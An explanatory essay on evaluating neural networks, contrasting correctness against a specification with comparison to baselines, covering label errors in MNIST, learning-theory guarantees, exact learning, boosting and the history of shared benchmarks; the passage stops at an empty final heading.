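# Why neural networks are judged by being better than an alternative rather than by being correct, and what this means for evaluating them

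## Two ways to judge a learned system

People can judge a computer program in two ways. The first is to check it against a specification, which is a precise, checkable statement of which outputs are right for which inputs. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input. The second is to compare the program with an alternative, called the baseline, and see which does better. The baseline may be a simple rule, an older method, another program or a person.

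Programmers aim for correctness when they write a routine that sorts a list. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules, and researchers and companies mostly judge them by comparing them with alternatives. This is largely because nobody has a precise definition of what makes a scrawl a 7 or a contract well drafted, so there is no definition against which to prove a network correct.

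### A routine with a specification

Sorting shows what a complete specification looks like. Let $a$ be the input list and $b$ the output. The routine must produce a $b$ such that

- $b_i \le b_j$ whenever $i \le j$, and
- $b$ contains the same elements as $a$, each the same number of times.

Both conditions are necessary, because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the ordering condition, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the condition on elements. Together they determine the output, because two ordered lists of numbers with the same elements are identical. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) expresses the whole contract in two lines of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

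With a specification this precise, one proof can cover every possible input list. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat, 2026) gives such a proof for a variant of patience sort, an old sorting method. The routine adds an element to the front or back of a growing sorted list if it fits there, and otherwise sets it aside. It then sorts the leftovers the same way and merges the two lists. The leftovers are always fewer than the elements it started with, so the routine must finish. The proofs that the result is ordered and has the right elements use Theorema and Rocq, two systems in which a computer carries out or checks the reasoning.

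Programmers rarely prove ordinary code correct, but they hold it to the same standard. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns the date after a given date. No one would accept the function if it were right on only 99 percent of dates. A single wrong date is a bug, even if the team decides not to fix it. But a correct function can still be useless if the specification described the Gregorian calendar and the customer wanted the Hebrew one.

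### A network without one

A program that names the digit in a small grey image is hard to write by hand. Michael Nielsen explains why in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A 9 has a loop on top and an upright stroke below, but anyone who tries to turn that description into a precise rule keeps finding exceptions.

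Researchers have labels instead. The usual collection is MNIST, 70,000 images of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students, each with a label from 0 to 9. The label records what the writer was supposed to write. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that a mark someone made as a 7 may look like a 1 to most other people. For each image, they asked roughly six people to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. On a subset of MNIST, the majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of images. They had deliberately included many hard cases in that subset, so the share across all of MNIST is probably lower.

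In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 100 suspicious labels among 10,000 MNIST images. Five people looked at each, and 15 labels were judged wrong. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same procedure found 2,916 wrong labels out of 50,000, nearly 6%. These judgments also depended on votes, since a label counted as wrong when fewer than three of the five viewers accepted it. For five of the 15 wrong MNIST labels, the viewers did not settle on a replacement. People who disagree about a handwritten digit can ask the writer or more readers, but they have no specification to consult, as they would if they disagreed about whether a list is in order.

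### What training does

A neural network for this task is a long calculation. Nielsen's simplest one starts with the brightness of each of an image's 784 pixels. Each of the 30 units in a middle layer multiplies every brightness by a separate number, called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Ten output units, one per digit, do the same with the 30 middle values, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest output. The weights and constants are adjustable, total 23,860, and start out random.

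Training adjusts them so as to lower the loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs lie from the labels. Nielsen uses

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \lVert y(x) - a(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $a(x)$ is the network's ten outputs for image $x$, and $y(x)$ is the ideal output under the label: 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the other nine. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight lowers $C$. The training program moves all the weights a little way in that direction, then repeats the step many times over. It does not minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change to a weight usually alters no answer at all and so gives no hint of which way to move.

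After one pass through the training images, Nielsen's network gave the labelled digit for 9,129 of 10,000 images it had not trained on. Its best score over thirty passes was 9,542. The training procedure contains nothing about loops or strokes, and only the labels specify the task.

### Error on the test set and error on new inputs

Those 10,000 images are the test set, which is kept out of training and used to estimate performance. Hardt (2025) states the rule in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: "Anything goes on the training set", and models are ranked by their performance on the test set. The separation matters because a program that only stored every training image with its label would score perfectly on those images but could not classify a new one. For the same reason, the MNIST test digits come from different writers than the training digits.

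Even a small leak spoils the estimate. Kästner reprints an experiment with 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, each row labeled yes or no at random. The experimenters used all 200 rows to pick the 25 columns that best matched the labels, and then divided the rows into training and test sets. No model can beat 50% on random labels in the long run, but the reported accuracy was 76% because the experimenters had used the test labels to choose the columns.

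Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what a test score measures. Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the penalty when model $f$ gives the answer $f(x)$ and the label is $y$; for digits it can be 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. The empirical error is the average penalty over the $n$ examples in the test set, and the expected error is the average over new inputs from the same source:

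$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

An evaluator can compute $\hat{R}$. What a user cares about is closer to $R$, which no one can observe.

MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost for about 25 years until Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. One network had an empirical error of 0.82% on the 10,000 released digits and 1.08% on the 50,000 reconstructed ones. Both are estimates of the same expected error, with a statistical margin that Yadav and Bottou put at about 0.2 percentage points for the smaller set and 0.1 for the larger.

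According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, such an estimate is sound if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and there are enough of them. A quoted error rate is incomplete unless the source is stated. Yadav and Bottou note, for example, that the students' digits were substantially harder than the Census employees', so a network has a different expected error on each group's handwriting.

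Expected error, even when known exactly, is an average over inputs, while correctness requires the right output for every input. A network with an expected error of 1% will misread about one new digit in a hundred, and the figure doesn't indicate which one. A sorting routine with the same expected error is broken, because it is supposed to sort every list correctly.

### Better, and good enough

If we can't judge a learned system by whether it is correct, we can still ask whether it is good enough and whether it is better than some alternative. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how 200 research papers report their evaluations, opens with these two questions. It compares the first to asking whether something is a good glass. A glass for a toddler should not break, while a glass for serving wine to one's boss should impress,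 and we can't tell which of these matters by inspecting the glass alone.

Whether a system is better than an alternative depends on the alternative. Nielsen asks of his own network, "Good compared to what?" Random guessing gets 10% of the test digits right, and a rule that uses only the overall darkness of the image gets 22.25%. A support vector machine, an older learning method, gets 94.35% with its default settings and more than 98.5% after careful tuning. Nielsen's small network gets 95.42%, which is better than all of these except the tuned support vector machine. These comparisons don't show whether a bank could use the network to read cheques.

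Suppose a postal service needs a system that reads at least 99% of postcodes correctly, judged against labels from its own staff. If the best system on the market manages 60%, it is better than every alternative but far from good enough, because it misreads 4,000 envelopes in 10,000 and the service can tolerate only 100. Now suppose two systems reach 99.95% and 99.9%. The weaker one misreads 10 envelopes in 10,000 rather than 5, but it is still good enough, and the service might sensibly buy it if it is cheaper or faster.

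The two questions inform each other. In his lecture slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, Kästner says that whether 99% accuracy is good depends on the problem. He imagines screening 10,000 people for a cancer that affects one in 2,000. A "model" that always reports no cancer is right for 9,995 of them and finds none of the five who are ill, yet it would pass a 99% accuracy threshold. Comparison with this trivial baseline shows that the threshold was badly chosen, but choosing a better one requires knowing the consequences of a missed cancer and of a false alarm, and what the physicians can catch.

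Kästner accordingly advises against speaking of a model's correctness at all, and prefers to ask whether it fits the problem.

### Where a specification exists, and where it does not

Kästner also writes that developers use machine learning precisely because they cannot specify what they want. This is a fair description of most practice, but too broad as a rule. Whether a specification exists depends on the task, whatever kind of program performs it, and people also train networks on tasks that have one.

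Arithmetic and formal proof have a full specification of what counts as correct. Anyone can check a product by multiplying, and a proof checker such as Rocq accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A network that writes proofs may fail often, and so not be a correct prover, but its users can still verify each proof it produces without relying on its average performance.

Many useful tasks are only partly specified. A programmer can test code written by a network, but the tests cover only some inputs, so code can pass them all and still fail on another input. For a system that steers aircraft away from each other, engineers can state and check the requirement that two aircraft never come within a certain distance. That requirement does not determine which of several safe manoeuvres is best, or how to weigh a needless alarm against a late one. Ordinary software is often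 only partly specified too. Kästner concedes that comprehensive formal specifications are rare in practice and that engineers routinely work from vague descriptions.

There is practically no specification for summaries, translations and matters of taste. As the slides describe, evaluators commonly score summaries and translations by their overlap with a text that a person wrote. But the human text is only one of many acceptable answers, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Digits also belong in this group. People agree about them far more than about prose, but Pavlovic and colleagues found complete agreement on only about 60% of the images in their deliberately difficult MNIST subset.

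Other fields also judge by comparison. No one can specify what a correct drug would do in each patient, so trials compare a drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. Forecasters score a weather model against simple rules, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today or like the average for the date. Neural networks are unusual because, unlike a patient or the atmosphere, they can be inspected completely. An engineer can print all 23,860 numbers in Nielsen's network, and the network will give the same answer every time it is given the same image.

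## Why training does not deliver a correct system

An engineer can print every weight in a network and still not know whether it gives the right output for every input. This would matter less if training reliably produced correct networks, but learning theory does not guarantee that. The theory, which is the branch of mathematics that explains why rules fitted to examples also work on new inputs, shows that a learned rule will probably do almost as well, on average, as the best rule of a given kind, but even that best rule may be poor.

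### The agnostic guarantee

Training picks one rule from a collection of candidates, called a class. For a network of a fixed design, the class contains one rule for every setting of the weights. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, assumed that some rule in the class gives the right label for every input. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) points out that real data rarely meet this condition, because labels contain noise and the class may not contain the right rule.

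Agnostic learning, which David Haussler and Michael Kearns and his colleagues introduced in the early 1990s, drops the assumption. Its guarantee covers any source of labelled examples and any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Given enough training examples, the learner returns a rule $g$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(g) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) + \varepsilon.$$

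Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class and $R$ is again the expected error, so the minimum is the expected error of the best rule in the class. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap in expected error that the developer will tolerate between the learned rule and the best one. The number $\delta$ allows for an unlucky random draw of training examples, since an unrepresentative sample can mislead any learner.

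The reasoning is short when the class has a finite number of rules, $M$:

1. Take one rule, fixed in advance. Its error on $n$ training examples is an average of $n$ independent results. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, the chance that it misses the rule's expected error by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$.
2. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $M$ rules is at most $M$ times as large. It stays below $\delta$ if $n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$.
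3. The learner now picks the rule with the lowest training error. Its expected error is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above its training error, which is no higher than the best rule's training error, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above the best rule's expected error. The two halves add up to $\varepsilon$.

For a million rules, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 350,000 examples. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.005 adds only about 46,000, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. For infinite classes, the VC dimension $v$ replaces $\ln M$, where $v$ is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. According to *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), the number of examples needed is then proportional to $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

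The guarantee holds even if every rule in the class is bad. If a fair coin decides each label, every rule has an expected error of 50%, so a learner that guesses meets the guarantee. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a source that a computer can sample from efficiently, but on which no fixed circuit is right with probability above one half. A class can also be too narrow for an easy task. A learner restricted to rules like Nielsen's darkness rule could meet the guarantee and still misread most digits. A richer class may contain a better rule, but its VC dimension is usually higher, so the learner needs more examples to find that rule.

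Even this relative guarantee is idealised for neural networks. Step 3 assumes that the learner finds the rule with the lowest training error, but a training program starts from a random network, makes small changes to reduce the error, and may stop at a rule with higher error. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that the definition of PAC learning leaves out computational efficiency. The bounds are also far too loose to explain why very large networks perform so well.

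### Regret

The agnostic guarantee assumes that all examples come from one fixed source, but some decisions are made in sequence while conditions change or an opponent reacts. Freund and Schapire (1997) begin *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* with a gambler who keeps losing on horses and decides to let his friends bet for him. He stakes the same sum on every race and splits it among $N$ friends. He would like to give it all to the friend who will do best, but he won't know who that is until the season ends.

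Their method, Hedge, starts by giving every friend the same weight. The gambler splits each stake in proportion to the weights. After each race he multiplies each friend's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is that friend's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed number below 1. Friends who lose therefore handle less of his money in the next race. Regret, which Freund and Schapire call net loss, is the gambler's total loss minus the total loss of the best friend. With a suitable $\beta$, they prove that over $T$ races

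$$L_{\text{gambler}} - \min_i L_i \le \sqrt{2T\ln N} + \ln N.$$

With 10 friends and 1,000 races, the regret is at most about 70, or 0.07 per race. Over 100,000 races the bound falls to 0.007 per race. The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, even one chosen by an adversary who watches how the gambler splits his money. But if the best friend loses 900 out of a possible 1,000, the gambler may lose 970 and still be within the bound. Like the agnostic guarantee, a regret bound compares the learner with the best of a given set of options, but does not show how good that option is.

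### Being right on every input

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that good average performance is the wrong goal for deductive reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic puzzles and working out an insurance payout from a policy's rules. In these tasks, the rules determine the right answer to every well-formed question, so a developer can reasonably want a system that is always right. György and colleagues call this goal exact learning, a term they take from work Dana Angluin published in 1988. They do not set this goal for image or speech recognition, where only the data define the task.

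Exact learning replaces the expected error with a worst-case loss:

$$R^*(f) = \sup_{x}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), Y) \mid X = x].$$

For each input $x$, the expectation averages the loss only over any randomness in the label, and the supremum takes the largest of these averages over all inputs. If every input has one right answer, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $R^*(f)$ is 0 for a rule that is always right and 1 for every other rule, including one that fails on a single input in a trillion.

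This is the same as asking the rule to do well under every possible distribution of inputs. Write $R_\rho(f)$ for the expected error when inputs come from the distribution $\rho$. Then

$$\sup_{\rho} R_\rho(f) = R^*(f).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the left side is never larger than the right. It is never smaller either, because $\rho$ can put all its weight on the worst input, or on inputs arbitrarily close to the worst. A benchmark tests a rule under only one distribution. György and colleagues see the consequence in how developers improve large language models, the networks trained to predict text behind chatbots. Developers find a benchmark on which the model does badly, add training data to cover it, train again, and then find another benchmark on which it does badly.

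The paper's main theorem gives a minimum number of examples for exact learning. Suppose two rules disagree on a random input with probability $p$. Then for at least one of the two rules, every learner given fewer than $1/(2p)$ random examples fails to identify that rule with probability at least 1/4, though which rule it is may depend on the learner.

The proof uses only the examples that the learner does not see. The chance that all $n$ examples miss the inputs on which the rules disagree is

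$$(1-p)^n \ge 1 - np,$$

which is more than 1/2 if $n < 1/(2p)$. When this happens, both rules give the training set exactly the same labels. The learner then returns the same answer whichever rule produced the labels, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The probabilities of failing on the two rules therefore add up to more than 1/2, so one of them must exceed 1/4.

### Greater than, or greater than or equal

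György and colleagues apply the theorem to comparing two whole numbers in binary. If each number has 20 bits, for example, the input has $d = 40$ bits. One rule answers yes when the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the other only when it is strictly greater.

Both rules are easy to represent because a single unit can compute the difference between the two numbers. It multiplies each bit by its place value, with a plus sign for the left number and a minus sign for the right, and adds the results. The first rule is true when the difference is at least 0, and the second when it is at least 1. Each is true for about half of all inputs, so the training set contains many examples of both labels.

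The rules disagree only on ties. For any left number, one of the $2^{20}$ possible right numbers equals it, so $p = 2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576. The theorem therefore requires at least $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ random examples. Even with that many, the chance that the training set contains no tie is about 61%. A developer who wants a 99% chance of including at least one tie needs about 4.8 million examples. For 64-bit numbers, the theorem's minimum rises to $2^{63}$, about nine quintillion.

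Suppose the developer wanted "greater than or equal" and training produced "greater than". The learned rule gives the correct answer on more than 99.9999% of random pairs of numbers. A test set of 10,000 such pairs has less than a 1% chance of containing a tie, so the rule will almost certainly get a perfect score. But if a bank used it to check whether an account held enough money for a payment, it would refuse every customer who tried to spend their exact balance, which happens more often than once in a million payments.

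A learner needs far fewer examples to get a low average error than to be correct on every input. György and colleagues compare the two for linear rules, which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold. For inputs of $d$ bits, about $d^2$ examples bring the average error below $1/d$, ignoring constants and logarithms, whatever the distribution of inputs. But a learner needs about $2^d$ uniformly random examples to distinguish a rule that always answers no from one that answers yes only when every bit is 0. For $d = 100$, the two figures are roughly $10^4$ and $10^{30}$.

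The theorem predicts failure on only one of two rules, but György and colleagues show that a developer using a symmetric learner can't count on it being the rule nobody wants. A symmetric learner has no built-in preference among input positions or between the two labels. Swapping the two numbers in every example of a training set for "greater than or equal" and flipping every label produces a training set for "greater than". A symmetric learner treats the two sets alike, so with uniformly random inputs it is as likely to fail on one rule as on the other. Simple networks like Nielsen's have this symmetry if their starting weights are random and as likely to be positive as negative. Transformers, the network design behind language models, have different symmetries, but György and colleagues state that a similar result applies to them.

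Training can even destroy an exact solution. György and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a type of logic problem exactly. Further training on examples of the same problem could make the transformer inexact, because greater confidence keeps lowering the usual loss even when every answer is right. For a linear rule, this eventually moves the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. That is not the exact boundary unless there are very many examples or they are carefully chosen.

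### Choosing the examples and the learner

The two comparison rules are hard to tell apart only because the examples are random. One tie with its label, which anyone could write down, is enough to distinguish them. György and colleagues therefore recommend teaching, in which someone who knows the target rule picks the training examples. They consider the learner that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each label. They prove that, for any linear rule on binary inputs of length $d$, some set of at most $2d+2$ examples makes this learner return exactly that rule. For two 20-bit numbers, that means at most 82 chosen examples instead of half a million random ones.

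The teaching set has to suit both the rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect a multi-layer network to do very badly with the same 82 examples, because a vast number of other rules would also fit so few examples. More flexible learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible.

Their second remedy is to build known facts about the task into the learner's design, which makes it less symmetric and leaves it fewer rules to tell apart. At the extreme, a learner that always returned "greater than or equal" would need no examples but could learn nothing else. A system that must handle ordinary language can't give up much of its generality.

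Developers can also change what the training examples contain. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic puzzles, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a question. They generated the puzzles in two ways, used only one kind for training, and tested the network on 2,048 of each kind. Earlier work had found that a network with near-perfect scores on one kind did badly on the other. When the training examples also spelled out every step of the reasoning, accuracy was 100% on the kind used for training and 99.9% on the other. This is a large improvement, but the network still had not learned an exact rule for solving the puzzles.

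Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) went further in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, training small networks that move across a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The networks learned from records of what a hand-written expert program read, wrote and did next as it did arithmetic the way children learn it at school. After training on 25 records of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, the networks added numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest size tested. Papazov and colleagues extracted explicit tables of states and actions from such networks and proved them equivalent to the expert programs for addition, multiplication and the simulation of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs for the networks themselves rest on further assumptions, which the experiments support.

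These results are consistent with the theorem on random examples. A record shows every intermediate step, and a few short sums already use the steps that long ones repeat. Final answers alone give much less information. Papazov and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by Mark Gold that no method can identify every computable function from input-output pairs, however many it receives. The Neural GPU, a 2015 network, handled random binary arithmetic on numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training, but later tests found failures on sums with long carries, which random numbers seldom produce. Because of this, Papazov and colleagues also tested numbers made of one repeated digit.

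*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports another success, a tiny transformer that provably evaluates logical formulas exactly. Both projects involve completely specified tasks. Papazov and colleagues also had to write a correct program for each task before they could train a network to imitate it.

### Are today's methods good enough?

György and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods are working. Larger models and more benchmarks keep reducing mistakes, so developers may reach exactness without aiming for it, or come close enough for all practical purposes. The paper's examples of failure come from models of 2023 to 2025, which made mistakes in counting, simple ciphers and short word problems. In one 2024 test, GPT-4 completed 0.6% of a set of travel-planning tasks. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often fix such problems, but reply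 that people are giving models more freedom to act, and that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measured the "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which a model solves every instance of a problem. Without a calculator and told to give only the answer, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly multiplied all 15,876 pairs of whole numbers up to 126. It then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, it was reliable only up to length 4, since it got 11000 wrong. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have longer horizons.

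Sato also found that accuracy and exactness need not improve together. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the version with 3 billion weights was more accurate than the one with 1.5 billion on products up to 99 × 99 (79.3% against 75.9%), but its zero-error horizon was shorter (15 against 20). The horizon is less stable than accuracy, because a single error can shorten it sharply. Rewording the question reduced the 3-billion model's horizon from 15 to between 9 and 12. So more training may well be enough for a user who can accept occasional errors, but rising average accuracy does not show that a model is getting closer to exact.

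Another objection is that nobody could tell whether exact learning had succeeded. Testing a network that compares two $m$-bit numbers on every possible input takes $2^{2m}$ trials. A computer could run the roughly one trillion trials needed for 20-bit numbers, but not the more than $10^{38}$ needed for 64-bit numbers. György and colleagues reply that mathematical verification may replace some of the trials, and that the goal of exact learning can guide the design of learning methods even when no one can confirm that a particular network has reached it.

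Finally, a developer can leave correctness to a proof checker, as Google DeepMind did in its theorem prover AlphaProof. György and colleagues accept this approach for problems already in formal notation. A problem in ordinary language must first be translated, usually by another network. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of statements correctly when the statements resembled its training data, and 46% when they did not. If the translation is wrong, the checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement.

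### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

The theorem of György and colleagues limits what a learner can do with too few examples. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves that for some problems an accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it, however much data or time the algorithm has.

They study the recovery of an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in a fast MRI scan. Many images fit the same measurements. A standard method chooses among them by minimising a quantity that favours simple images, and Colbrook and colleagues prove that networks exist that approximate its solutions. They then show that for every whole number $K$ above 2 there are well-behaved classes of these problems in which all of the following hold:

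- No algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can produce a network accurate to $K$ digits with probability above one half.
- An algorithm can produce one accurate to $K-1$ digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can produce one accurate to $K-2$ digits from very little data.

A computer can read any finite number of digits of the numbers that define a problem, but never all of them, so it has to work with approximations. A small problem of the same type shows why this matters. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two numbers close to 1, and suppose we want $x_1$ and $x_2$ that satisfy $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 = 1$ and make $|x_1| + |x_2|$ as small as possible. If $a_1$ is slightly larger than $a_2$, the solution is close to $(1, 0)$. If it is slightly smaller, the solution is close to $(0, 1)$. Suppose an algorithm reads two equal numbers digit by digit. It has to answer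 after finitely many digits, and those digits would also fit a slightly larger or a slightly smaller $a_1$, so no single answer is close to correct in both cases.

The theorem concerns specially constructed classes, so it does not mean that networks for MRI must fail. Colbrook and colleagues also prove that, under conditions typical of MRI, an algorithm can compute accurate networks that are also stable, meaning a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the image. They built such networks and confirmed their stability in tests.

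Accuracy and stability can conflict. If two quite different images produce almost the same measurements, a network that recovers both accurately is unstable, because a tiny change in its input must greatly change its output. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result for classification. For many simple problems, training networks of a fixed design produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

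### From slightly better than chance to any accuracy

One classic theorem gives much more reason for optimism. A weak learner is a method that produces rules only slightly better than guessing, with an error of at most $1/2 - \gamma$ on a yes-or-no question, for some small positive $\gamma$. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that any weak learner can be turned into a strong one, whose error is as small as desired. In his example, an algorithm that is right on 51% of inputs is enough, provided it achieves this for every distribution of inputs.

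Running the weak learner many times on the same source and taking a vote does not work in general, because the rules may all make the same mistakes. Schapire's construction changes the examples between runs:

1. The weak learner produces a first rule from the original examples.
2. It produces a second rule from a filtered supply in which the first rule is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half, so that the first rule is no help.
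3. It produces a third rule from examples on which the first two disagree.
4. The combined rule takes the majority vote of the three.

If each rule has error at most $a$ on its own supply, the vote has error at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$. An error of 40% becomes 35.2%. Repeating the process with the combined rule as the new weak rule gives 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. The six levels together use up to $3^6 = 729$ of the original weak rules.

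Freund and Schapire later found a simpler method, AdaBoost, by adapting the gambler's weights from Hedge. AdaBoost puts the weights on training examples instead of friends. Suppose the first rule is right on examples that carry 60% of the weight. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of those examples by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so their total falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as the total for the mistakes. Under the new weights the first rule is no better than a coin toss, so the weak learner has to find a different rule. After $T$ rounds, the final rule is a vote among the $T$ rules, in which more accurate rules count for more.

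If every rule beats chance by at least $\gamma$ on its weighted examples, the error of the final rule on the training set is at most

$$e^{-2\gamma^2 T}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.1$, each rule is right on at least 60% of the weight. With 1,000 training examples, the training error is a multiple of 1/1,000, so it must be zero once the bound falls below 1/1,000. This happens when $T > \ln(1000)/(2 \times 0.1^2) \approx 345.4$, so it takes 346 rounds. With $\gamma = 0.01$, which corresponds to the 51% in Schapire's illustration, it takes 34,539 rounds.

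A perfect score on the training set does not guarantee a perfect score on new inputs. Freund and Schapire bound the VC dimension of the final vote. For 346 simple rules from a class of VC dimension 2, the bound is about 20,600, which is too large to give any useful guarantee about new inputs with only 1,000 examples.

Noise undermines the assumption that the weak learner always beats chance. Suppose the training set contains the same scrawl twice, once labelled 7 and once labelled 1. If each copy carries half the total weight, no weak learner can beat chance, because every rule gets exactly one copy wrong. AdaBoost tends to move towards such weightings because it keeps adding weight to the examples its rules get wrong, which often include mislabelled ones. As da Cunha and colleagues note, AdaBoost relies heavily on the assumption that some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Versions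 of boosting that drop this assumption, including their own, again give the agnostic guarantee of an error within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best rule in the class.

Even with perfect labels, boosting guarantees only an error of at most $\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. The learner can be sure of distinguishing "greater than or equal" from "greater than" on random 20-bit numbers only if $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-20}$, so it again needs millions of examples. Schapire's filtering has the same problem, because once the first rule is wrong only on ties, the second step needs about a million random examples to find each mistake.

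## Why the field came to trust comparisons

None of these theorems lets a developer predict which of two learning methods will misread fewer digits, so researchers have to run both on the same data and count the mistakes. For decades many of them did not do this, and comparison on shared data began as a reform.

### Shared data and common tasks

In the late 1950s, several American laboratories were trying to get computers to read handwriting, and each tested its own method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, made it possible to compare methods. They had 50 people write the 26 letters and ten digits, and scanned the 1,800 characters onto punch cards. *Document Systems Analysis* (Nagy, 2010) dates their conference paper to March 1959. Highleyman and Kamentsky also rebuilt a method whose inventors, Bledsoe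 and Browning, had reported an accuracy of 78.4%, and found that it reached 19.6% on the Bell Labs characters.

In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail his data to anyone who paid for copying and postage, though he warned that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine". Bledsoe trained his method on data from 40 of the writers and tested it on data from the other ten. According to Orr and Kang, this is probably the first documented split into a training set and a test set.

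Speech recognition adopted shared tests later, after losing people's trust. Liberman tells the story in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing the field of relying on promises: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. After the letter, most American companies and academics either limited themselves to very small problems or left the field.

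Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at the US defence research agency DARPA in 1986, had to persuade sceptics that this would not happen again. He gave every group the same task, training material and test material, and an automatic scoring method defined in advance. Liberman calls this the common task method, and says Jelinek's group at IBM already worked this way internally. One of the first shared collections, TIMIT, contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. In *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

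The method gave funders evidence of gradual progress and newcomers a defined task with the data to work on it. Liberman credits it with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades, until speech recognition and machine translation became useful in many applications without any major breakthrough.

Neural-network researchers were slower to adopt the habit. Prechelt's *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Neural Network Learning Algorithm Evaluation Practices* examined 113 articles on learning algorithms that two leading journals published in 1993 and the first half of 1994. It found that 34% made no quantitative comparison with any known algorithm, only 19% compared with more than two, and 70% used no real data. Prechelt set what he called a very modest standard, which required at least two problems with real or realistic data and a comparison with at least one other algorithm,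 and 85% of the articles failed to meet it.

Prechelt left out borderline articles and short notes so as not to exaggerate the problem. He also rejected the excuse that a completely new approach has nothing to be compared with. He argued that if its inventors claim it is useful, a comparison is the best way to find out. His counts could expose bad evaluations, but they could not show that an evaluation was good, because an article with many comparisons could still have used irrelevant measures or biased problems.

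### Rankings on new data

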